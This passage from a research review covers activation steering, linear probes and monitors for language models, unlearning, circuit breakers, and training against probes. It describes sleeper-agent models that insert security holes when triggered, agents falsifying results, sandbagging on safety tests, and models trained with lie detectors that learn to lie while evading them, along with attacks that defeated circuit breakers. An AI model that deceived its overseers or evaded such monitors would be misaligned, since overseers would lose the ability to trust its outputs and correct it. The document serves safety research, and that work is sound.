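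Torop and colleagues detected inversion without generating text by measuring how steering one head affected later heads. Adding either kind of vector raises the concept's score in the edited head. In later heads that detect the concept, scores tend to rise with a normal vector and fall with an inverted one. The average slope of those later scores against steering strength distinguished normal from inverted vectors with 81 per cent accuracy. They present this pattern as a symptom of inversion, not an explanation. One possible explanation is that some heads signal that a concept is already present, which causes later parts of the network to add less of it.

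They then applied the check to inference-time intervention, which picks the heads that best detect a concept and pushes them all the same way. Flipping the sign for heads with a negative slope improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 per cent. All three failures were in Qwen. In Gemma, when the aim was to raise the truthfulness score, the original method left it at 0.71 and the corrected one raised it to 0.82. When the aim was to lower the score, the original method raised it to 0.75 and the corrected one lowered it to 0.65. Inverted heads may therefore explain why other researchers found that inference-time intervention works well in some models and not in others.

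This also limits Braun's second predictor, the separation between the two groups of activations. Good separation predicted that steering was more likely to work in Braun's tests on whole layers, but in a single head it doesn't guarantee that steering will push the output in the intended direction. The only reliable way to find out is to steer the model and read what it writes.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

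Panickssery and colleagues suggested using CAA to audit a model before its release. Safety training makes a model less likely to misbehave on familiar inputs, but unusual prompts can still bring the behaviour out, and auditors can't try every prompt. Adding a vector is a quicker way to look for such behaviour. If adding a small vector makes a model deceive or help with an attack, the model might also do so in use. Finding no small vector that has this effect could be a stronger guarantee of safety than finding no misbehaviour on a set of test prompts.

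The evidence on reliability weakens both halves of this argument. A vector can create activations that no prompt would produce, so the behaviour it triggers may never occur in use. A vector that triggers nothing is even harder to interpret, because it may have the wrong sign, the behaviour may have no good linear direction, or the method may not suit that model. Before concluding that a behaviour is absent, an auditor should therefore show that the same vector can trigger it in a model known to have it.

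## After 2023: reading activations with probes

An auditor can also read a model's activations without changing the model. Researchers who do this mostly use linear probes, which are older than representation engineering. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate probe at each layer of image classifiers to predict an image's category. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. Training the probes did not change the network, whereas some later methods use probes to train the model itself. According to Barez and colleagues, language researchers were asking similar questions at about the same time, such as whether a sentence's length or grammatical categories could be predicted from a layer's activations.

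In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, the probes' error fell at almost every step, from 99 per cent on the raw image to 31 per cent after the last block of layers. A probe measures how easy information is to extract rather than how much there is, so its error can fall even though a layer can't add information about the image that the previous layer lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion. Printed as computer code, the file contains everything in the picture, but only the picture lets a person see the lion in time to run.

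They also found that probes can do well on an untrained network. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8 to 2 per cent before any training, because even random layers can make classes easier to separate. A probe with too many inputs may also fit meaningless labels. So an accurate probe doesn't by itself show that the network learned the concept.

### The Geometry of Truth

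In *The Geometry of Truth*, which appeared in the same month as *Representation Engineering*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether a probe trained on one kind of true and false statement could classify quite different ones. They used templates to write simple, undisputed statements about city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They also wrote versions with "not" and statements joining two claims with "and" or "or", and borrowed messier datasets from other researchers.

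Marks and Tegmark needed to separate truth from plausibility, because language models are trained mainly to predict likely text. In LLaMA-2-70B, the truth of a plain statement about a city correlated with its probability at 0.85. For the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". They also trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text. These probes did worse than chance at identifying true statements in datasets where true statements tended to be improbable, so the truth probes must have detected something other than plausibility.

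The classifier that Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt failed on negated statements, and Marks and Tegmark suggest a reason. A model may represent both whether a statement is true and whether the things it mentions are closely associated, as Paris and France are. Suppose the first number in an activation stands for truth and the second for association. Plain true statements sit at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1), so the difference in means is (2, 2), which mixes the two features. Negated true statements sit at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1). Averaged over both kinds, true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0), which contains only the truth feature.

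Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. Probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons classified the statements about Spanish words with over 95 per cent accuracy in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. Transfer was worse in the 7-billion-parameter model, where activations for the comparisons clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty".

Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression with the difference in means, which they call mass-mean probing. For new data similar to the training data, they adjust the direction using the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the activation's numbers vary together within each class:

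$$p(x) = \sigma\big((\mu^+ - \mu^-)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} x\big)$$

The adjustment cancels noise that the activation's numbers share, as in the earlier example of an attention head with two outputs. Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression finds this adjusted direction when the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. Their proof gives a mathematical basis for Li and colleagues' guess about why probe weights steered LLaMA-7B poorly.

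### Testing the truth direction by intervention

To find out whether the models used these directions, Marks and Tegmark showed them two labelled statements about Spanish words and then a third to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third statement when it was false. The result is a normalised indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

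$PD$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", for true statements ($PD^+$), false statements ($PD^-$) and false statements after the edit ($PD^-_*$). If these are 0.6, −0.6 and 0.3, the effect is 0.9 / 1.2, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means that, after the edit, the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. The table gives the effects for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

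| Training statements | Logistic regression (13B / 70B) | Difference in means (13B / 70B) | Contrast-consistent search (13B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.55 | 0.77 / 0.58 | – |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 / 0.61 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.31 / 0.55 |
| Larger than | 0.28 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.67 | – |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.07 / 0.54 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.08 / 0.57 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.18 | 0.70 / 0.68 | – |

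The difference in means had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons between truth directions, including those from the reverse experiment, which made models reject true statements. Its lead was wide in the smaller model but often narrow in the larger one.

The last row weakens the conclusion, because a direction that captures only how likely text is moved the models nearly as far as most truth directions did, perhaps because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for these Spanish words. An intervention on the negated statements would have separated the two explanations better. Marks and Tegmark also concede that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with their statements.

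The test also covers only how a model labels a statement. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, repeated it on Llama-3.1-8B for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy. On conversations unlike the training data, adding the high-stakes direction changed the model's verdict on a conversation by more than the full gap between low and high stakes, but its replies hardly changed. Logistic regression gave the best probes and the difference in means gave the best steering directions for deception and high stakes, but the reverse was true for sycophancy. They suspect the reversal comes from the sycophancy data, in which paired replies differ mainly in the last word.

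*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why a language model would have a truth direction. It suggests that true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false near false, so a model that tracks which kind of text it is reading can predict the rest better. The paper's one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line.

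### Probes for hidden behaviour

A model might behave well when people are checking it and badly otherwise, so that its outputs give no warning. In April 2024 Anthropic reported testing probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to act this way. These models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024.

The researchers made a detector from one contrast pair, two texts in which the assistant answers "no" or "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" They used the difference between the two activations as a reading vector, and it separated the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from the others with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. The detector read only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the contrast pair did not mention dates or code.

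The same detector found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training. Detectors built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached 98.7 per cent, while those built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent. Finding that direction required labelled examples, but its success shows how far apart the activations for normal and misbehaving cases were. At middle layers, the direction along which the activations for coding questions varied most corresponded to whether the model was about to misbehave.

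That separation may come from the way Anthropic inserted the backdoor. The researchers acknowledged that a model might not show such a clear signal if it learned to deceive during ordinary training.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, took a more conventional approach. According to Bajwa and Poesio, they trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using pairs of examples in which the assistant begins the same statement of fact, but the system prompt tells it to be honest in one and deceptive in the other. The setup is close to Zou and colleagues' honesty experiment. Apollo tested the probes on cases very different from the training data, in which a model hid insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests. Logistic regression was best at separating deceptive replies from unrelated text.

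On a set of role-played lies, Apollo's probe reached an AUROC of 0.964, while Bajwa and Poesio's version on the 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the gap mainly to model size. They report a similar gap for high-stakes conversations (0.96 against 0.755), but McKenzie and colleagues, who built the high-stakes probe, measured a gain of only three points between 8 and 70 billion parameters. So other differences between the experiments probably matter too.

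A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results reached an AUROC of 0.979 on records of AI agents at work. With the threshold set so that 2 per cent of innocent turns raised a false alarm, it caught 56.8 per cent of the falsifying agents, and at 1 per cent it caught 18.9 per cent. If false alarms were independent, a 2 per cent rate per turn would flag about a third of innocent agents at least once over 20 turns.

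### Cheap monitors for deployed models

The main practical advantage of probes is that they need little computation. A company that checks every conversation with a second language model of similar size roughly doubles its computing bill. A probe adds only a few multiplications because it uses activations the model has already computed. According to Bajwa and Poesio, McKenzie and colleagues' probe for detecting high-stakes interactions rivalled fine-tuned language models with as little as a millionth of the computation.

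*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests resemble legitimate security work, so false alarms are likely. The team trained the probes on labelled prompts, including harmless ones chosen because they looked harmful, and tested them on kinds of input missing from the training set.

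Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe averages its score over all tokens, so if an attack takes up ten tokens of a 10,000-token prompt, and those tokens score 5 while the rest score −1, the average is about −0.99 and the probe misses the attack. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues got better results by using the highest token score, or by averaging over windows of ten tokens and using the highest average. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

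Their best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error measure combines missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms from ordinary traffic. In a cascade, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. Passing on 8 per cent of prompts gave a lower error than either method alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. The team also reports that a cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, presumably with fewer prompts passed on.

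Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for Claude. According to *Exstill* (2026), a linear probe screens all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers Anthropic's system, reports that combining probes with a small classifier can resist attacks better than the small classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computation. The researchers set every system to refuse 0.1 per cent of a collection of ordinary conversations, and their tests covered questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

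The combination works partly because a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes. If each independently misses a tenth of attacks, only a hundredth get past both, whereas two similar classifiers might miss the same tenth. But an attack that scores low on the first probe never reaches the classifier. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, but their results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, which makes monitoring the clearest practical use of activation reading so far.

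### Where labels displaced the 2023 recipe

Zou and colleagues' method, linear artificial tomography, contributed mainly a way of designing data. Anthropic's sleeper-agent post names it as closely related work, and Apollo's pairs also keep the text constant while changing the instruction. But in both projects the researchers knew which member of each pair showed the behaviour, so they could find the direction by subtracting averages or training a classifier, without principal component analysis. Greenblatt's early suggestion that ordinary probes would work as well has held up in this area.

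Production monitors all use labels. Zou and colleagues had hoped to avoid human annotators, and developers now often do so by having language models supply the labels. GPT-4o wrote the pairs for the high-stakes probe. Anthropic trained its probe on the probabilities assigned by a larger classifier, which carry more detail than yes-or-no labels. This approach is cheap and works for requests that a capable model can recognise as harmful, but it doesn't help with the diamond in the vault, where the labeller can't detect what went wrong.

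### Probes on new kinds of input

A probe learns from labeled examples, and its performance often drops on others. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe on role-played lies in Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 on one set of insider-trading cases, 0.706 on another, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Keeping only the components of the activations that seemed relevant to deception raised the last two scores to 0.881 and 0.662.

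A model may represent deception along many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect deceptive arguments, repeatedly removing the direction they had found and training again. They found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. A probe that uses only one of these directions might work on its training data but miss deception that appears only along another.

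*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara et al., 2026) criticizes probes that read a single layer because they may respond to particular words. It instead trains a small recurrent network on the changes between successive layers, and reports better transfer between tasks. Because this classifier is not linear, it does not provide the simple direction that made probes easy to interpret and reuse for steering.

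### Directions that reverse during a conversation

A direction's meaning may change even within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to tell correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. For each question, they subtracted the wrong answer's score from the right answer's, then added up the results. A question contributes 3 if the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, or −3 if those scores are swapped.

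Telling the model that it was "opposite day" turned the probe's total score negative within a few exchanges. The probe might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data and fitted a more robust direction. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it explains chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores on questions about the conversation's topic reversed, so the probe rated false answers as factual.

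Gemma's answers changed too. It got 77.8 per cent of the chakra questions right without a prior conversation and none right after one, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. This is a problem for a lie detector that looks for a conflict between what a model writes and what it represents as true, because here both changed together.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. When two copies of a model argued in the text about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth with each speaker. A story on the same theme that was clearly presented as science fiction had much less effect. Contrast-consistent search did no better than the labelled probe, and sometimes also failed on the general questions. In separate tests, adding the same steering vector at different points in a conversation could push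 the model's answers in opposite directions.

The experiments cover only a few conversations, and the researchers read the activations after inserting an answer, so they could not show that the model uses this direction to choose what to write. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one. A developer who checks a probe's stability on a small model could therefore miss the problem in a larger one.

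## After 2023: training models on their own representations

LoRRA, the training method in the 2023 paper, adjusts a model until its activations match a chosen target, without scoring the words the model writes. Researchers have since used similar losses to make models forget dangerous knowledge and stop partway through harmful answers. They disagree about whether developers should train a model against the probes they use to monitor it.

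### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a jailbreak can get past a refusal. A model that no longer holds the knowledge would have nothing to reveal. Researchers call the removal of knowledge from a trained model unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, offered both a test of dangerous knowledge and a method for removing it. (Nathaniel Li, the first author, is not the Kenneth Li of inference-time intervention.)

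The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical threats. Academics and consultants wrote the questions at a cost of over $200,000. Publishing the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions cover neighbouring topics or single components of an attack. The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a fair stand-in for the withheld ones.

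The method needs a forget set, made of text on the dangerous subjects, and a retain set, made of Wikipedia text. Each passage goes through a frozen copy of the original model and through the copy in training. If $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the two copies' activations at one layer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\big\|h_{\text{new}} - (h_{\text{old}} + c\,u)\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\big\|h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}\big\|^2$$

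The first term shifts the activations on dangerous text by $c\,u$, and the second penalises any change on the Wikipedia text. Training changes the weights of only three layers, which saves memory.

In one version, which the team called contrastive unlearn tuning (CUT), $u$ is a steering vector, calculated as the activation for a prompt such as "You are a novice at penetration testing" minus the activation for the same prompt with "an expert". The better-known version is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Its target is a fixed random vector multiplied by a large constant, according to Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. RMU therefore needs no direction for the concept, because it only has to leave the later layers with activations they can't use.

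The table gives the results for CUT. Of the methods compared with CUT, SCRUB, an older unlearning method, preserved the most general knowledge. The first three columns are percentages, and guessing would score 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 7.11 |
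| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B after SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 | 7.09 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |

Both models' accuracy fell close to chance on the dangerous questions and, on average, much less elsewhere. However, accuracy on ordinary virology and computer security also fell sharply, which the averages hide. The Wikipedia text included nothing that would make the method preserve introductory virology. The team had collected biology and computing texts for the retain set, but the method worked better without them, because texts so similar to the forget set tended to bring the unlearned knowledge back.

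Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge remained after unlearning. Linear probes trained to pick the right answer from the unlearned model's activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated jailbreak got the original Yi-34B to answer two test prompts in under 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. Two prompts make a very small test, however. The loss also only requires altered activations at one layer, so a model could produce gibberish while some of the knowledge remained in its weights.

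RMU became a standard baseline, and papers on newer methods now report better results. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing all features regardless of what they encode. The method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) lowered WMDP scores more than RMU did on Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B, while retaining slightly more general knowledge.

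### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues extended RMU from removing a body of knowledge to preventing harmful answers of any kind. They reasoned that attackers can keep inventing new prompts, but the activations behind a harmful answer should be much the same whichever prompt led to it. A defence that acts on those activations, which they called a circuit breaker, wouldn't need to anticipate the attack.

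Training again uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful replies. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama-3, examples of refusals. Because Llama-3 normally refuses harmful requests, running one through it would mostly produce the activations of a refusal. The researchers therefore deleted the requests and kept only the harmful replies.

They named the main technique representation rerouting. It trains low-rank adapters, as LoRRA does, with the loss

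$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big) + c_r\,\big\|h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}\big\|$$

where the first term applies to the harmful replies and the second to the retain set. Suppose the original activation for a harmful reply is (3, 4). If training leaves it there, the cosine is 1 and so is the penalty. If training moves it to (4, −3), which is at right angles to the original, the penalty is zero. LoRRA specifies where an activation should go, while rerouting only requires it to leave its old direction. The weight $c_r$ starts near zero and rises as $c_s$ falls, until the two are equal. RMU's random target failed to converge when the researchers tried it here.

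They tested the result with no attack and with nine kinds of attack. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer for the model. The representation attack uses the 2023 paper's tools to shift the model's activations along a refusal direction. Except in the last column, the table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Representation attack | Average of all ten | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
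|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.8 | 95.0 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 7.60 |
| Mistral-7B, trained against one attack | 16.5 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 31.7 | 6.00 |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 4.9 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 7.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4 | 84.9 | 91.2 | 38.1 | 8.05 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 1.2 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 3.8 | 8.00 |

Circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate by about 90 per cent and barely changed the models' conversation scores, but they made the models refuse more ordinary requests. On a set of everyday conversations, Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent and Mistral's from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent.

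The paper also compares circuit breakers with a linear probe that reads the activations and stops the model whenever a token scores as harmful. The researchers trained the probe on the same data and set its threshold so that the two defences had about the same rate of false refusals. Over five settings, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 32.6 per cent of the time without a defence, 9.0 per cent with the probe and 3.1 per cent with circuit breakers. The probe gave most of the protection without changing the model, but the attackers didn't know about it, and a better-informed attacker would probably do better against it.

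Later adversarial testing showed that circuit breakers were weaker than these figures suggest. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reached a 100 per cent success rate with a modified attack on the input embeddings.

Nine of the ten people who wrote the circuit-breaker paper, including Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks, listed the company Gray Swan AI as an affiliation, and the code appears under its name. The paper also introduces Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. Attacks on Cygnet succeeded 0.8 per cent of the time on average. People with a stake in a product ran these tests, which is a further reason to give weight to outside tests.

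### Learning the edit, or learning the vector

Other researchers trained the edit and left the model alone. *ReFT* (2024), short for representation fine-tuning, keeps all the model's weights frozen and learns a small change to its hidden states. The main version, LoReFT, is

$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The rows of $R$ are a few perpendicular directions of length one. $Rh$ gives the activation's current scores along them, and $Wh + b$ gives the scores it should have. For example, with the single direction $R = (0.6, 0.8)$, the activation (3, 1) scores 2.6. If $Wh + b$ is 5, the edit adds 2.4 times the direction, which moves the activation to (4.44, 2.92) and raises its score to 5.

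The older operations are special cases of this formula. Setting $W = R$ cancels the two terms that depend on $h$, so the formula adds a constant vector, as in ordinary steering. Setting $W$ and $b$ to zero removes the direction by projection.

ReFT changes a model's activations and is trained with the ordinary loss on output text. LoRRA instead changes the weights and computes its loss on the activations. ReFT learns whichever directions improve the answers, so no one has to choose a concept.

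On eight sets of common-sense questions, LoReFT brought LLaMA-7B to an average accuracy of 80.2 per cent, against 74.7 for standard low-rank adapters, with less than a twentieth as many trained parameters. On arithmetic it did worse, scoring 42.6 per cent against 46.9. Its developers suggest that the edit's effect fades over a long answer, because LoReFT changes only some positions in the prompt and a worked solution can run far beyond them. They chose their settings on data separate from the test sets and complain that many rival papers don't, so the comparison probably isn't biased in LoReFT's favour.

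Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, put a chosen vector into the weights. Ackerman made an honesty vector for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat from the 2023 paper's true and false statements, with honest and dishonest personas, by taking the difference in means. The model then trained on true-or-false questions with a loss in two parts. One part was

$$0.5 \times \frac{1 - \cos(h, v)}{2}$$

which is zero when the activation $h$ points along the honesty vector $v$ and 0.5 when it points the opposite way. The other part, with less weight, was the usual loss on the answer, which kept the model's text from breaking down.

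For comparison, Ackerman fine-tuned the same model on the answers alone and also steered the original with the vector. Two other language models then judged which of two replies was more honest. On 21 prompts that gave the model a reason to lie, such as selling holidays at a dirty resort on commission, one judge rated the vector-trained model more honest than the original on 71 per cent and less honest on 19 per cent. For the model trained only on answers, the figures were 33 and 24 per cent, and most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

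The activation term seems to have helped training on single letters generalize to prose. But ordinary fine-tuning was a weak baseline because it also had only letters to learn from, as in the comparison by Panickssery and colleagues. Ackerman also trained different parts of the layers for the two methods. The vector-trained model beat the steered one too, but with only 41 prompts in total, the difference could be chance.

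### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in work from Anthropic, bringing reading, steering and training back together. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) follows their method and computes each vector as a difference in means. *VSPO* (2026) places the vectors in the representation engineering literature and describes using them to monitor shifts in a model's personality and to intervene on those shifts during or after training.

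The new step was preventative steering. To stop a model from picking up a bad trait from its fine-tuning data, the researcher adds the vector for that trait during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose the training data contain flattering replies that require a sycophancy score of 5, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 4. If the researcher uses the vector to add 4 at every training step, the weights don't need to change to supply it. Once the researcher removes the vector, the score drops back to about 1.

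In practice, preventative steering protects models only partially. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three small open models on data that showed each trait. Without steering, the measured trait rose from 4–34 per cent to 89–100 per cent. With the strongest preventative steering, sycophancy ended at 28–76 per cent, depending on the model, and hallucination at 70–95 per cent.

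Chen and Arditi had recommended preventative steering because it preserved MMLU scores. Tang and colleagues also found little change in MMLU scores or in the coherence of the replies. However, fine-tuning on the hallucination data had made the models much more willing to help with harmful requests, and adding the hallucination vector during training reversed most of that increase. On one benchmark, harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 72.3 per cent of the time without the vector and 4.4 per cent with it.

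The change happened to be in the safer direction, but the sycophancy vector raised a Llama model's compliance on the same benchmark slightly, from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so a change that small could be noise. The large changes are less likely to be noise, and they fit the older observation that pushing along one direction disturbs others.

### Training against the monitor

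Unlike preventative steering, a more direct approach would penalise the model during training whenever a probe detects something bad. Critics call this the "most forbidden technique". They worry that a model can lower its score either by behaving better or by misbehaving in a way the probe doesn't detect.

A small example shows how a model could evade a probe while still representing deception. Suppose the probe reads only the first number of an activation, and a deceptive reply produces (2, 1), where both numbers reflect the deception. Training against the probe can change this to (−1, 1). The probe no longer detects the deception, but later layers can still use the second number. Boxo and colleagues found nearly 100 usable directions for deception in some models, so a model may have many other ways to encode the information. Training doesn't put this pressure on a monitor that is kept out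 of it.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested the worry that models trained with a lie detector learn to evade it. They used about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. A probe flagged suspected lies for a careful labeller, and an ordinary labeller judged the rest. The reward was 1 for a truthful reply, −1 for a lie the probe caught, and 2 for a lie it missed, because the ordinary labeller preferred the lie.

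If the probe catches a share $p$ of lies at random, lying earns $2 - 3p$ on average, which is worse than telling the truth once $p$ passes one third. But a model that learns which lies go unnoticed can keep earning 2 even when the detector is good. Consistent with this, some models trained with a reinforcement learning method that let them try out their own replies lied more than 85 per cent of the time and evaded the detector. They became honest if the detector caught enough lies or if a strong penalty kept them close to the original model. Under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of replies and so allows little exploration, deception stayed under 25 per cent at realistic detector accuracy.

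The probe in this experiment read the activations of the original model, not those of the model in training. The trained model could therefore evade it only by writing lies that produced honest-looking activations in the original model, not by changing its own activations. The experiment tests whether a model can learn to fool a fixed detector more than whether it can learn to hide its thoughts.

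*Features as Rewards* (2026) has a similar arrangement, in which a probe on the original model's features rewards corrections of invented facts. It reports 58 per cent fewer hallucinations, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model inventing fewer facts. The rest came from inserting corrections into its answers, and the system also picked the best of 32 attempts.

Other studies tested whether probes can still detect a trait after training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that after DPO with preferred replies selected using probes, new probes could still detect toxicity well, much better than after training with an ordinary text classifier. Including the probe's score directly in the loss for supervised fine-tuning did not have this advantage.

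The most direct test so far is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from ETH Zurich and Tübingen. At each step the model writes replies, and a probe gives each token a score $z$, which is positive for harmful or dishonest text. The loss is $\max(0, 1 + z)$, plus a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless requests. Before that penalty, a token that scores −0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and one that scores below −1 has a loss of zero.

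With a frozen probe, the activations crossed to the safe side but the harmful behaviour continued, as the critics had predicted. When the researchers kept training the probe after every model update, the behaviour changed too. Harmful answers fell substantially, the models resisted jailbreaks better, and a reasoning model lied less under pressure. The method also balanced safety and ability better than DPO on the same amount of data. Sometimes the change was odd. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

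After a model was trained against probes, a newly trained linear probe could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as in the original model. The penalty applies to replies that the model writes, while the probes learn from a fixed set of labelled replies, so the model can still distinguish harmful text from harmless text while writing only harmless text.

The fixed collection also limits the result, because the probe can keep up with the model only if people have already labelled examples of the behaviour. Harmful instructions are easy to label, but nobody has labelled examples of a form of deception they haven't yet noticed. So even if a newly trained probe recognises labelled lies, training may have hidden other kinds of deception from it.

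The argument became public when Goodfire, an interpretability company, set out a plan in *Intentional design* to steer training as it happens, using its tools to shape what a model learns from each example. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, objects that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades the technique. It concedes that choosing which parts of a training update to apply is different from penalising bad thoughts, but leaves open whether the difference is enough to avoid this problem.

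Neel Nanda defended this research in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*. He didn't know whether using such methods on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thought it would be a mistake not to find out. He also saw little immediate risk, because the large laboratories would first have to rework their highly optimised training software to use them. One commenter doubted this and asked whether a company couldn't just use them in the later stages of training.
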